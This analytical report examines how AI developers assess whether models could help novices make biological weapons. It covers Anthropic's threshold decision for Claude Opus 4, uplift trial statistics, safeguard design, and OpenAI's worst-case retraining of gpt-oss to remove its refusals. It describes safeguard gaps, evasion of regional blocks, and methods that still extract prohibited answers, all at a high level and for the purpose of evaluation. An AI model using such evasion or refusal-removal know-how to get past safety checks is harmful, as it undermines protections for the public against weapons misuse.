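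Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules, saying that existing powers were adequate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override a veto.

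## Claude Opus 4 and the decisions that risk could not be ruled out

Congress has not required AI developers to prove that their models cannot enable biological weapons, but two of the largest developers have applied a burden of proof to themselves. Anthropic did so first, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its tests did not establish whether the model could help someone make such a weapon, and Anthropic added protections because of that doubt.

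### The threshold and the tests

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model that reaches a set level of dangerous capability must have matching protections. The company pledged in 2023 not to release certain models until it had measures that could constrain them, and Opus 4 was the policy's first real test, as Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

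A model crosses the threshold in question if it significantly helps people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Anthropic explains in the system card, its technical report on the model, that it measures this help against the tools people had in 2023. A fixed baseline is sensible because it keeps a long series of small increases from looking harmless.

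Most of the tests were "rule-out" tests. A model that does badly on one is probably below the threshold, but a model that does well is not necessarily above it. "Rule-in" tests, which could show that a model has crossed the threshold, are harder to run and usually need human participants.

| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| People draft a plan for acquiring a weapon | Acceptable if the model raises scores no more than 2.8 times | 2.53 times |
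| Two long virology tasks | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 83% and 72% |
| Virology troubleshooting questions | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above it |
| Questions about biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 of 33 |
| Four sets of laboratory research questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Getting a design past DNA screening | One complete success | None |

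These results are mixed, and some are less informative than they look. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already beaten the experts at virology troubleshooting, so Anthropic could no longer use that test to rule out risk. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports the same problem with most published multiple-choice tests in biology. The scoring on the long virology tasks allowed Opus 4 five attempts, which overstates how much it would help a real user who could not tell which attempt was right. On the weapons questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor, but Anthropic considered the grading unreliable.

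Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte also spent three days questioning the model. They found substantially more risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but the model also made critical errors that would have caused many real attackers to fail.

### The company's own uplift trial

For the first test in the table, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans.

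On average, the internet group scored 25% (± 13 points), people with Opus 4 scored 63% (± 13), and people with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, scored 42% (± 11). Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic called the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the capability.

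The statistics support that reading. If the ± figures show the spread of individual scores and each group had nine people, the 95% range for uplift is about 1.7 to 3.7 times for Opus 4, which includes values well above the limit, and about 1.1 to 2.5 times for Sonnet 4, all below the limit. Anthropic did rule out the capability for Sonnet 4.

The trial could not have shown high uplift, though. The internet group scored 25%, so even a score of 100% in the other group would have been an uplift of only four times, below the upper cut-off of five. A developer required to show low uplift could therefore have passed or failed this trial, but a critic required to show high uplift could not have used it to do so, whatever the model's capabilities.

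Writing a plan is also much easier than carrying it out. Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot in 2024 with eight people, some of whom had Claude, and observed no uplift. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) notes that both groups did surprisingly well at the tasks, which were fairly basic. That makes the pilot poor evidence about uplift, since people who can already do a task have little to gain from help. It also casts slight doubt on the old reassurance that novices fail in the laboratory, which larger independent trials have since examined. The same article reports that people inside the company disagree about the size of the risk.

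Even this modest trial was unusual. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one such trial for Anthropic and none for six other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

### From "not ruled out" to "treat as dangerous"

The result counted against Opus 4 because of one clause in the policy. The policy requires stronger protections if models reach the threshold and also, as Anthropic explained when it announced the decision, "if we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below" it. This second condition puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has to show that its model lacks the capability and must apply the stronger protections if the tests are inconclusive.

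Anthropic lost fairly little by taking precautions with Opus 4. It released the model with extra filters and tighter security, and reserved the right to remove them if later tests showed that the model did not need them. A company can reasonably take such precautions without believing that its model is dangerous. Even a one-in-five chance that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold would justify filters that most customers never notice, though it might not justify withholding the model.

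Anthropic described the decision as proactive and said its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard than it was sure it needed. This understates how binding the policy was, because the wording left the company little choice once it had concluded that it could not rule out the capability.

OpenAI reached a similar position two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can use a web browser and carry out tasks by itself. It rated the product "High" for biological and chemical capability, which it defines as able to give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. It said that the rating was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help. In August it rated GPT-5 the same way and again said that it lacked definitive evidence.

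Anthropic said it could not rule out the capability, and OpenAI said it could not prove that the capability was present. Both statements could be true of the same model.

### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic now uses separate thresholds for known and new chemical or biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making known weapons, and CB-2 covers new ones. Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

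The evidence for CB-1 is mostly a comparison. Opus 5.5 is "broadly as capable as" earlier models that Anthropic had "conservatively treated" as having this capability, so Anthropic treats it the same way. When describing Claude Mythos 5.1, another September model, Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether *any* model passes the threshold. There is also some direct evidence. *CB Threat Models*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's risk assessments, says that an earlier Mythos model likely crossed the threshold. That model gave specific advice that saved even experts a lot of time, though this falls short of enabling a beginner to do the work.

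Sixteen months after Opus 4, Anthropic's precaution had become its standing assumption. By October 2026 the company applied it even to Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model, which it checked only with automated tests. Test results now have little effect on the decision at this threshold, because few new models are weak enough for Anthropic to rule the capability out.

For CB-2, Anthropic still argues that its model lacks the capability. Specialists who tested Opus 5.5 found that it struggled to come up with new ideas, sometimes misdescribed the scientific literature because it relied on summaries of papers, and made errors that people without expertise in the area did not notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce human experts.

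How reassuring this is depends on the wording of the threshold, which Anthropic changed in 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old description focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new one asks whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but it makes the weaknesses in Opus 5.5 matter more, because a team with its own experts would catch some of the errors that an amateur would miss.

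The change might also have affected an earlier decision. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the old wording, someone could well argue that such a model had met the threshold. Anthropic gave the general-release version broader biology safeguards, so the disputed rating made less practical difference.

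Anthropic says that testing by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, supported its findings on how well Opus 5.5 can do AI research. It names no outside organisation that confirmed the biological ratings, though it has used one before. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes tests by specialists working with CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI.

### Proving the safeguards instead

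Once a developer assumes that its model could help, it needs a safeguards argument. Anthropic uses several kinds of safeguard, and the evidence for them varies a lot in quality:

| Safeguard | What it does | Evidence from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | The model declines dangerous requests | In one cyberattack case, it refused nine in ten openly malicious requests |
| Real-time filters | Separate software blocks dangerous questions and answers | Attempts to get past the safeguards succeeded much less often in tests before release |
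| Monitoring | Software and investigators look for misuse afterwards | Accounts that it has found and banned |
| Rewards for finding flaws | Outsiders report weaknesses and the company retrains the filters | Its record of finding and repairing them |
| Vetted access | Approved users get help that the filters deny to others | The checks on those users |
| Protection against theft | Attackers cannot copy the model and run it without filters | More than 100 security controls |

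The tests of the filters are the most useful evidence here because they measure how often an attack succeeds. A list of banned accounts includes only the people Anthropic caught, so it doesn't show how many it missed. Counting security controls measures effort rather than effectiveness, although some of the controls are clever. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so a large model would take a long time to copy and staff would have a chance to notice.

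Anthropic also has a fairly narrow claim to prove. The protections it added in 2025 are meant to block methods that reliably extract long, detailed help with a weapon, not to withhold every fact, such as a chemical formula that anyone can look up. One bad answer therefore does not refute the company's claim, and a tester can check the claim by looking for a method that works repeatedly. Outside testers still get prohibited answers from the leading companies' models. Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected people to discover new methods and that it would have to keep repairing its filters.

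Even good filters don't help if a company fails to apply them. In September 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described a gap that Anthropic had found in its own systems and disclosed. The company admitted that before April, an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its suppliers.

Anthropic used another Claude model to search the contractors' conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 others, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap added to real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. An auditor would have had to check where the company had switched the filters on to discover that 133 million conversations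 bypassed them, because no test of the filters themselves would have revealed it.

### The cost of blocking the wrong person

When Anthropic added its filters in 2025, it acknowledged that they would sometimes block legitimate questions. The restrictions on its most capable models go further. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, which reprints a Financial Times article, reports that Claude Fable passes most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8. A biologist who asks Fable for help still gets an answer, but usually from a less capable model. This matters most for hard problems, which are the reason the biologist wanted the better model.

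Such a restriction would do the most harm during an outbreak. A public health laboratory studying a new virus needs to know how it spreads, why it makes people so ill and which drugs might stop it. Someone planning an attack might ask much the same questions. If a filter delayed the laboratory by two days, more people could die.

Vetted access is the main remedy, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all offer some form of it. Anthropic releases its most capable model in two versions, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is the same model with fewer restrictions, for approved customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in June that the AI industry could build on drug companies' existing procedures for handling dangerous materials.

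That would work well for a large drug company, which has a compliance department and can apply months before it needs the model. But a provincial hospital laboratory may not learn that it needs approval until the day an outbreak begins. AI developers could reduce this problem by approving public health agencies in advance, much as governments register laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

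### Five cases in which intent was unclear

The opposite error is to help someone who should have been blocked. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including the five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the users in these cases had evaded regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work.

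Hiding the purpose of research is suspicious, but evading a regional block is weaker evidence of bad intent. A scientist in a country where Anthropic does not sell Claude might do it just to use the product. Intent is rarely clear from the research either, because work on a vaccine can look a lot like work on a weapon. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation", according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. The company said it had erred on the side of caution in all five cases.

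Anthropic may therefore have cut off some people doing legitimate work. Outsiders cannot tell, because Anthropic did not name the researchers or their institutions, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. There are good reasons not to accuse a scientist publicly on uncertain evidence, but withholding the names also prevents the scientist's colleagues and independent experts from correcting a mistake.

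None of the biological cases involved Fable or Mythos models. Fable's broader safeguards may have helped, but the evidence for this is weak because the models were on sale for only part of the period and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

### A judge in its own case

Anthropic chose the threshold, the tests, the cut-offs and the people who graded the results, and it can change any of them. The National (2026) quotes a user of the social network X who dismissed the threat report as more claims from Anthropic that "cannot be verified".

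A company may be suspected of understating a danger to get a product out, or of exaggerating it to advertise how powerful the product is. Yet Anthropic has published information that serves neither purpose well, such as the filter gap, and in May 2025 it decided that it could not rule out the risk from Claude Opus 4, even though the main numerical result was favorable.

Anthropic gave up little by ruling against Opus 4, however, because the safeguards were ready and it could sell the model with them. A better test of self-regulation is whether a company follows its own rule when doing so would hurt its business. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February, and that it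 would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

There is a reasonable argument for the change, since a company that pauses alone leaves the public with its rivals' models. But the pledge committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not prove its case, and without that consequence the burden of proof is much weaker.

According to *Section 2* of the online notes on Anthropic's assessments, the new policy also puts less weight on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on overall assessments of risk. This is more realistic when so many tests have become too easy. But it is harder for outsiders to check, because a judgment that the overall risk is low depends on who is judging, whereas anyone can see that 2.53 is less than 2.8. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the protections Anthropic gave that model in early 2026 but thought the process behind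 the decision "is breaking down".

Outside reviewers who are given access can reach a verdict that a company is unlikely to reach about its own work. METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on whether AI could automate research and development, and had access to material that the public could not see. Anthropic had concluded that the catastrophic risk was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." That is different from finding the risk high, and it concerns a different danger from biological weapons.

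Better reporting would help too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological tests, including what each test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decision. With that information, a reader could spot a cut-off that no model could reach.

Anthropic kept some of its thresholds and results for Opus 4 secret because they were sensitive, but gave its complete assessment to the outside partners who tested the model. Such partners can check the company's reasoning without publishing anything dangerous, but they cannot overrule the company.

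## The uplift trials

Anthropic's in-house trial of Claude Opus 4 was small and tested only planning. In a later independent trial, 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, half of them with access to AI models. The results do not show whether the models gave novices much practical help or little.

### The first trials tested planning

In 2024, OpenAI and the research organisation RAND each compared people who had the internet and a language model with people who had only the internet. RAND's trial had 45 participants with varying expertise. OpenAI's had 100, half of them biologists with doctorates and half undergraduates. Neither trial found a statistically significant uplift.

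Peppin and colleagues, who reviewed these trials, note that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in most of the published studies, so the studies are less independent of each other than they appear. The trials also covered only information and planning, and until recently the only experiments on practical work were pilots with ten people or fewer.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers defined a novice as someone with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most participants were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological science, so they probably knew more biology than the average member of the public.

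The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. They then worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, using low-risk materials, on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants knew what they had to achieve, but had to work out the method and choose the supplies themselves. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

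The main measure, which the researchers had fixed in advance, was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so, as did five of the 76 without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain account by the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the results for each task:

| Task | Succeeded with AI and internet | Succeeded with internet only |
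|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Most experts had expected a bigger effect. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. The researchers had assumed 40% and 19% when deciding how many people to recruit.

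The AI group did better in some respects. They grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached that step. The step counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because many of them include the same people, since a person who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. The difference in growing cells was also just short of statistical significance. It became significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended at least 35 sessions, but this was one of several comparisons, and excluding people who stopped attending can bias a randomised trial.

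The models were weakest where the work needed exact details. The AI group placed its first orders sooner but was no more likely to order the right things, because the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and supplies. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with the models came to think less of them, while those without them became more convinced that AI would have helped.

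### What the numbers rule out

The completion rate in the AI group divided by the rate in the internet group is 0.79. With so few successes, that ratio is very uncertain. A standard approximation for the standard error of its natural logarithm uses the number of successes and the size of each group:

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of ln 0.79 and converting back gives a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 2.8. Hong and colleagues used a better method for small counts and got 0.24 to 2.62. The models may therefore have done anything from cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to more than doubling it. If two more people with AI had finished, the ratio would have been 1.2 instead of 0.8.

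The same data can also be expressed as a difference. The AI group's rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, with an interval from roughly −10 to +7 points. Whether the trial satisfies a burden of proof depends on who has to prove what:

| Claim about these models, tasks and novices | Does the trial establish it with 95% confidence? |
|---|---|
| AI raises the completion rate | No |
| AI less than doubles the rate | No |
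| AI less than triples the rate | Yes, narrowly |
| AI adds less than 10 percentage points | Yes |

A critic who had to show harm would fail, and so would a developer who had to rule out a doubling. But a developer whose safety plan set a limit of 10 percentage points would pass.

It would pass partly because the tasks were so hard. If only 6% of people can do something unaided, a model has to raise the success rate to 16%, more than two and a half times as high, to add 10 points. A limit expressed as a ratio has the opposite flaw. In the internet group, 55% managed to grow cells, so even a perfect assistant could not have doubled the success rate. A regulator who limits uplift therefore needs to specify the task and the success rate without AI, or a developer could pass by choosing a convenient test.

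### How many people would be enough?

Suppose the models really made no difference and 6% of each group would complete the core tasks. To have an 80% chance of excluding a doubling, the number of people in each group would have to be about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × (0.94 ÷ 0.06) ÷ (ln 2)² ≈ 510

That is more than 1,000 people in total, nearly seven times as many as took part. If the models really raised the rate by 40%, ruling out a doubling would take about 1,600 people in each group, because the true effect would be closer to a doubling.

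A critic would need fewer participants. If AI doubled the rate from 6% to 12%, a trial with about 360 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial of 153 people had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of roughly that size, so either side could be right and still be unable to prove it with a trial that small.

Trials of easier tasks need fewer participants to give a clear result. If 40% of the internet group succeeded and AI had no effect, about 50 people in each group would be enough to rule out a doubling of the success rate. But success at a task that 40% of beginners can do without AI is weaker evidence about who could make a virus.

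Even a trial in which everyone failed would leave some doubt, because the 3/*n* limit for test questions, known as the rule of three, applies to people too. If all 77 people with AI had failed, the true success rate could still have been nearly 4%, or nearly 400 successes among 10,000 similar people who tried.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model to get more information from their data. They estimate that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches the earlier interval by coincidence.) They also estimate a probability of about 86% that AI helped at all. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, these figures imply roughly a one-in-eight chance that AI at least doubled the success rate.

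This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, and "a modest benefit" is a fairer summary than "no effect". But the researchers chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, and it extends the results of five tasks to others that nobody tested. The estimate also covers only single tasks, and a model that helps with those may still leave most people unable to complete the whole sequence.

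### Better results at a computer

AI helped novices much more when the work was done on a computer ("in silico"). In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds such as English or philosophy, and 47 had studied science or engineering and could program.

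The ten each worked on many questions, alternating between having AI models and having only the internet. Most of the 47 did a single long task, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one condition. The study was therefore only partly randomised, and everyone knew which condition they were in.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer instead of the probability. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half, which is still a large effect. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts without AI scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each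 question.

The two studies used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so newer technology does not explain the gap. Chance also seems an unlikely explanation, because the upper end of the interval for the laboratory trial's main result is well below 3.5.

The simplest explanation is that a person taking a written test can copy the model's answers. In the laboratory, someone still has to recognise contaminated cells, notice a mistake in the instructions and repeat a delicate step until it works. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did with the models' help, so a person who knows almost nothing about virology can look very capable on a written test by trusting the model completely.

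Some of the gain may also come from the models' help in finding information. On one long virology task, the researchers gave both groups the key scientific paper, and the AI group scored slightly lower than the internet group, 53% against 58%. This fits the idea that much of a model's value elsewhere came from finding the right source. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

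Mistakes also accumulate in the laboratory, whereas a novice who gets one exam question wrong can still get the next one right. Anyone who failed any of the three core tasks failed the main measure, and success at the virus task depended on first succeeding with cells.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that governments and developers must either demonstrate that models "do not meaningfully reduce the difficulty of dangerous biology" or install much stronger safeguards. A developer would therefore need either an inability argument or a safeguards argument, and inconclusive tests would lead to precautions, as they did for Claude Opus 4.

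The researchers have better evidence for the first half of this demand than for their claim that existing safeguards fail. They report that 90% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. But participants were answering test questions, many of which a developer may be content to let its model answer, and the researchers relied partly on what participants happened to write in their responses.

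### What a larger trial would not fix

Recruiting 1,000 people would narrow the intervals, but several other problems would remain.

The laboratory trial's first limitation is its age. It ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, according to a co-author's reflections published by METR (2026). By August 2026, Anthropic was saying that its Fable 5 model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, Hindustan Times reports. The trial cannot show how much that model would help a beginner, but it does provide a baseline for people without AI. That baseline should change more slowly than the models, and researchers can use it to judge later results.

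Harmless tasks can also make the risk look higher or lower than it is, and it is hard to say which. The participants had a stocked laboratory, safety training and no reason to hide. A real attacker would have to buy equipment without attracting attention, and then combine the separate steps. But a determined attacker could take a year, while the participants had only 156 hours each, could not study in the evenings and could not ask anyone for help.

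Participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Experience, better training or software built around the models could improve the results. But heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter users, so practice alone might not make a large difference. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

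An average can also hide the results of unusual people, and an attack would need only one such person. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, about two people in each group should have completed the core tasks. Four did in one group and five in the other, which suggests that the successes were concentrated among a few able participants. Suppose, as an invented example, that one person in 100 has a talent for this work, and that AI raises such a person's chance of success from 10% to 60% but does not help anyone else. The average success rate would rise by only half a percentage point, and a group of 77 would have nearly an even chance of including no such person.

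Researchers could select talented people by testing applicants, or recruit trained biologists, who can recognise a bad suggestion and ask better questions. According to METR, trials with experts would be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define if the task is original research.

A final difficulty is estimating how success at laboratory tasks affects the chance of an attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports one estimate from a survey about the trial. Forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. This is informed guesswork, from a group that had mostly overestimated the effect of AI in the first trial. Still, a regulator who wanted to turn a limit on risk into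 a limit on uplift would need a figure of this kind.

### Thin evidence of risk, or thin evidence of safety?

Peppin and colleagues agree with the researchers Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey that the existing tests are poor, but the two groups expect better tests to move the estimate of risk in opposite directions.

Peppin and colleagues want evidence about the whole chain from intention to harm. At the end of 2024, they knew of no experiment that linked better access to information with success at the later stages. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access those stages require. They therefore want governments not to require tests that lack a sound theory of how harm would occur, and to pay more attention to models built specifically for biology.

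In *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by doing and cannot easily put into words. A chatbot could not supply such skills, but Brent and McKelvey think making a weapon depends on them much less than assessors assume. They point to people without formal training who completed difficult technical projects, and argue that written instructions can convey most of what such projects require. They also examined three models from 2024 and judged that these could already give accurate guidance. In their view, common tests miss the help that models give to both skilled people and beginners.

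In the laboratory trial, more than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells, which was supposed to be a good example of tacit knowledge because students traditionally learn it from a mentor. This supports Brent and McKelvey's doubts about tacit knowledge. But those people succeeded without AI, so the result also suggests that videos and web pages already supply much of what a model could add. The low success rates at the other core tasks support Peppin and colleagues' view that practical obstacles still matter.

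Neither argument establishes how large the risk is. The trials Peppin and colleagues reviewed had at most 100 participants, too few to show that uplift was small. Brent and McKelvey's examples show that some untrained people succeed at hard projects, but not how many others tried and failed. Accurate instructions do not guarantee that a novice can follow them successfully, and uplift should be measured against what the person could have found elsewhere.

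The practical disagreement is mostly about what to do by default. Peppin and colleagues want good evidence of danger before governments direct policy at general-purpose models. Brent and McKelvey worry that weak reassurance will create a false sense of security. In the version of their paper that RAND published in December 2025, they say that better tests could guide safeguards before release, but that broader measures may still be necessary. Hong and colleagues' interval of 0.24 to 2.62 is compatible with both positions.

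### Who could run the next trial?

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took a team of four more than a year. METR compares this with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading sets of biology test questions. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial large enough to rule out a doubling would cost about $13 million. It might well cost less, since the researchers would not have to design everything again.

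Finding staff may be harder than finding money. METR's author thinks the main shortage is of people who can organise such a trial. He or she proposes running one about twice a year to check the faster tests that developers use for each release. This schedule would suit a model whose developer can tighten its safeguards later. Developers would need to prepare the stricter safeguards before the results arrive, because good filters can take months to build.

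An AI company could pay for a trial without running it, which would avoid some of the suspicion that surrounds in-house results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, and two charitable funders helped fund the laboratory trial. The funders had no authority over the design, but the Forum and one other funder each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. A stricter arrangement would commit the researchers to publishing the results whatever they were, except for details that might help an attacker.

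Sharing one trial between several companies would also save money, but it would make the results harder to use as evidence for or against any one of them. In the laboratory trial, people could switch freely between models from three companies. If the AI group had done much better, nobody could have said with confidence which company's model was responsible. If a law required each developer to prove its own case, researchers would need a separate group for each model, and several hundred more people each time.

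Governments are another possible source of money. In October 2026, the UK announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit with £100 million of public funding. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more, largely in credits for using their models, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which appears to reprint the government's announcement. The public money alone could pay for about 70 trials like the one in Massachusetts, at the exchange rate in Reid's *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (2026), which prints euros where it means pounds.

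The announcement does not mention uplift trials. The lab will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. Hindustan Times describes the lab's second aim as making sure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. The government's own wording, about understanding and preventing biological threats, is less specific. If the lab did test models, it would be judging products from two of its largest supporters.

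Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) may be better placed. Its team on chemical and biological misuse already includes virologists and behavioural scientists, the specialists an uplift trial most needs. AISI is also due to receive an extra £120 million, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Two trials a year at the original price would cost just under £3 million.

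## Models that anyone can download

Regular uplift trials are most useful to a developer that can tighten its safeguards when the results are worse than expected. A developer that has published its model's weights can't do that, because other people can run and retrain their own copies. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that after such a release, attackers could remove a model's refusals and the company could not add protections or revoke access.

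A safeguards argument is almost useless for an open-weight model, because filters and account monitoring protect only the copies on the developer's own servers. The developer needs an inability argument that covers every version a skilled stranger might make from the weights, possibly with methods that don't exist yet.

### The worst that gpt-oss could do

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, the smaller of which can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often their models refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that refusal rates measure only the released version, not versions an attacker could make by modifying it.

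The OpenAI team therefore played the attacker. They imagined someone with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make the larger model stop refusing requests and get better at biology, and kept the resulting model private.

They then asked whether the retrained model reached "High", OpenAI's threshold for meaningful help to novices. Its scores were above those of human experts on some tests and below them on others:

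| Test | Experts' score | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions about biological threats | About 20% | Higher |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Higher |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (a strong expert), 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median) | Lower |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36% (a strong expert) | Lower |

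The team also compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, the two models scored about the same on average. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after retraining.

This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, but it relies on o3 being a safe baseline. o3 was already better than most experts at virology troubleshooting, and nobody had shown how far below the threshold it was. Wallace and colleagues also admit that an attacker with more data or better software might get better results from gpt-oss than they did.

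Three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, examined the method. They read an early draft and some unpublished details, had an hour to question the team, and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 but declined three that the reviewers had marked as urgent. One was to use stronger supporting software in every test, which OpenAI expected to make little difference. Another was to drop the test on published procedures from OpenAI's thresholds because it covered real troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI replied that this would leave a major gap.

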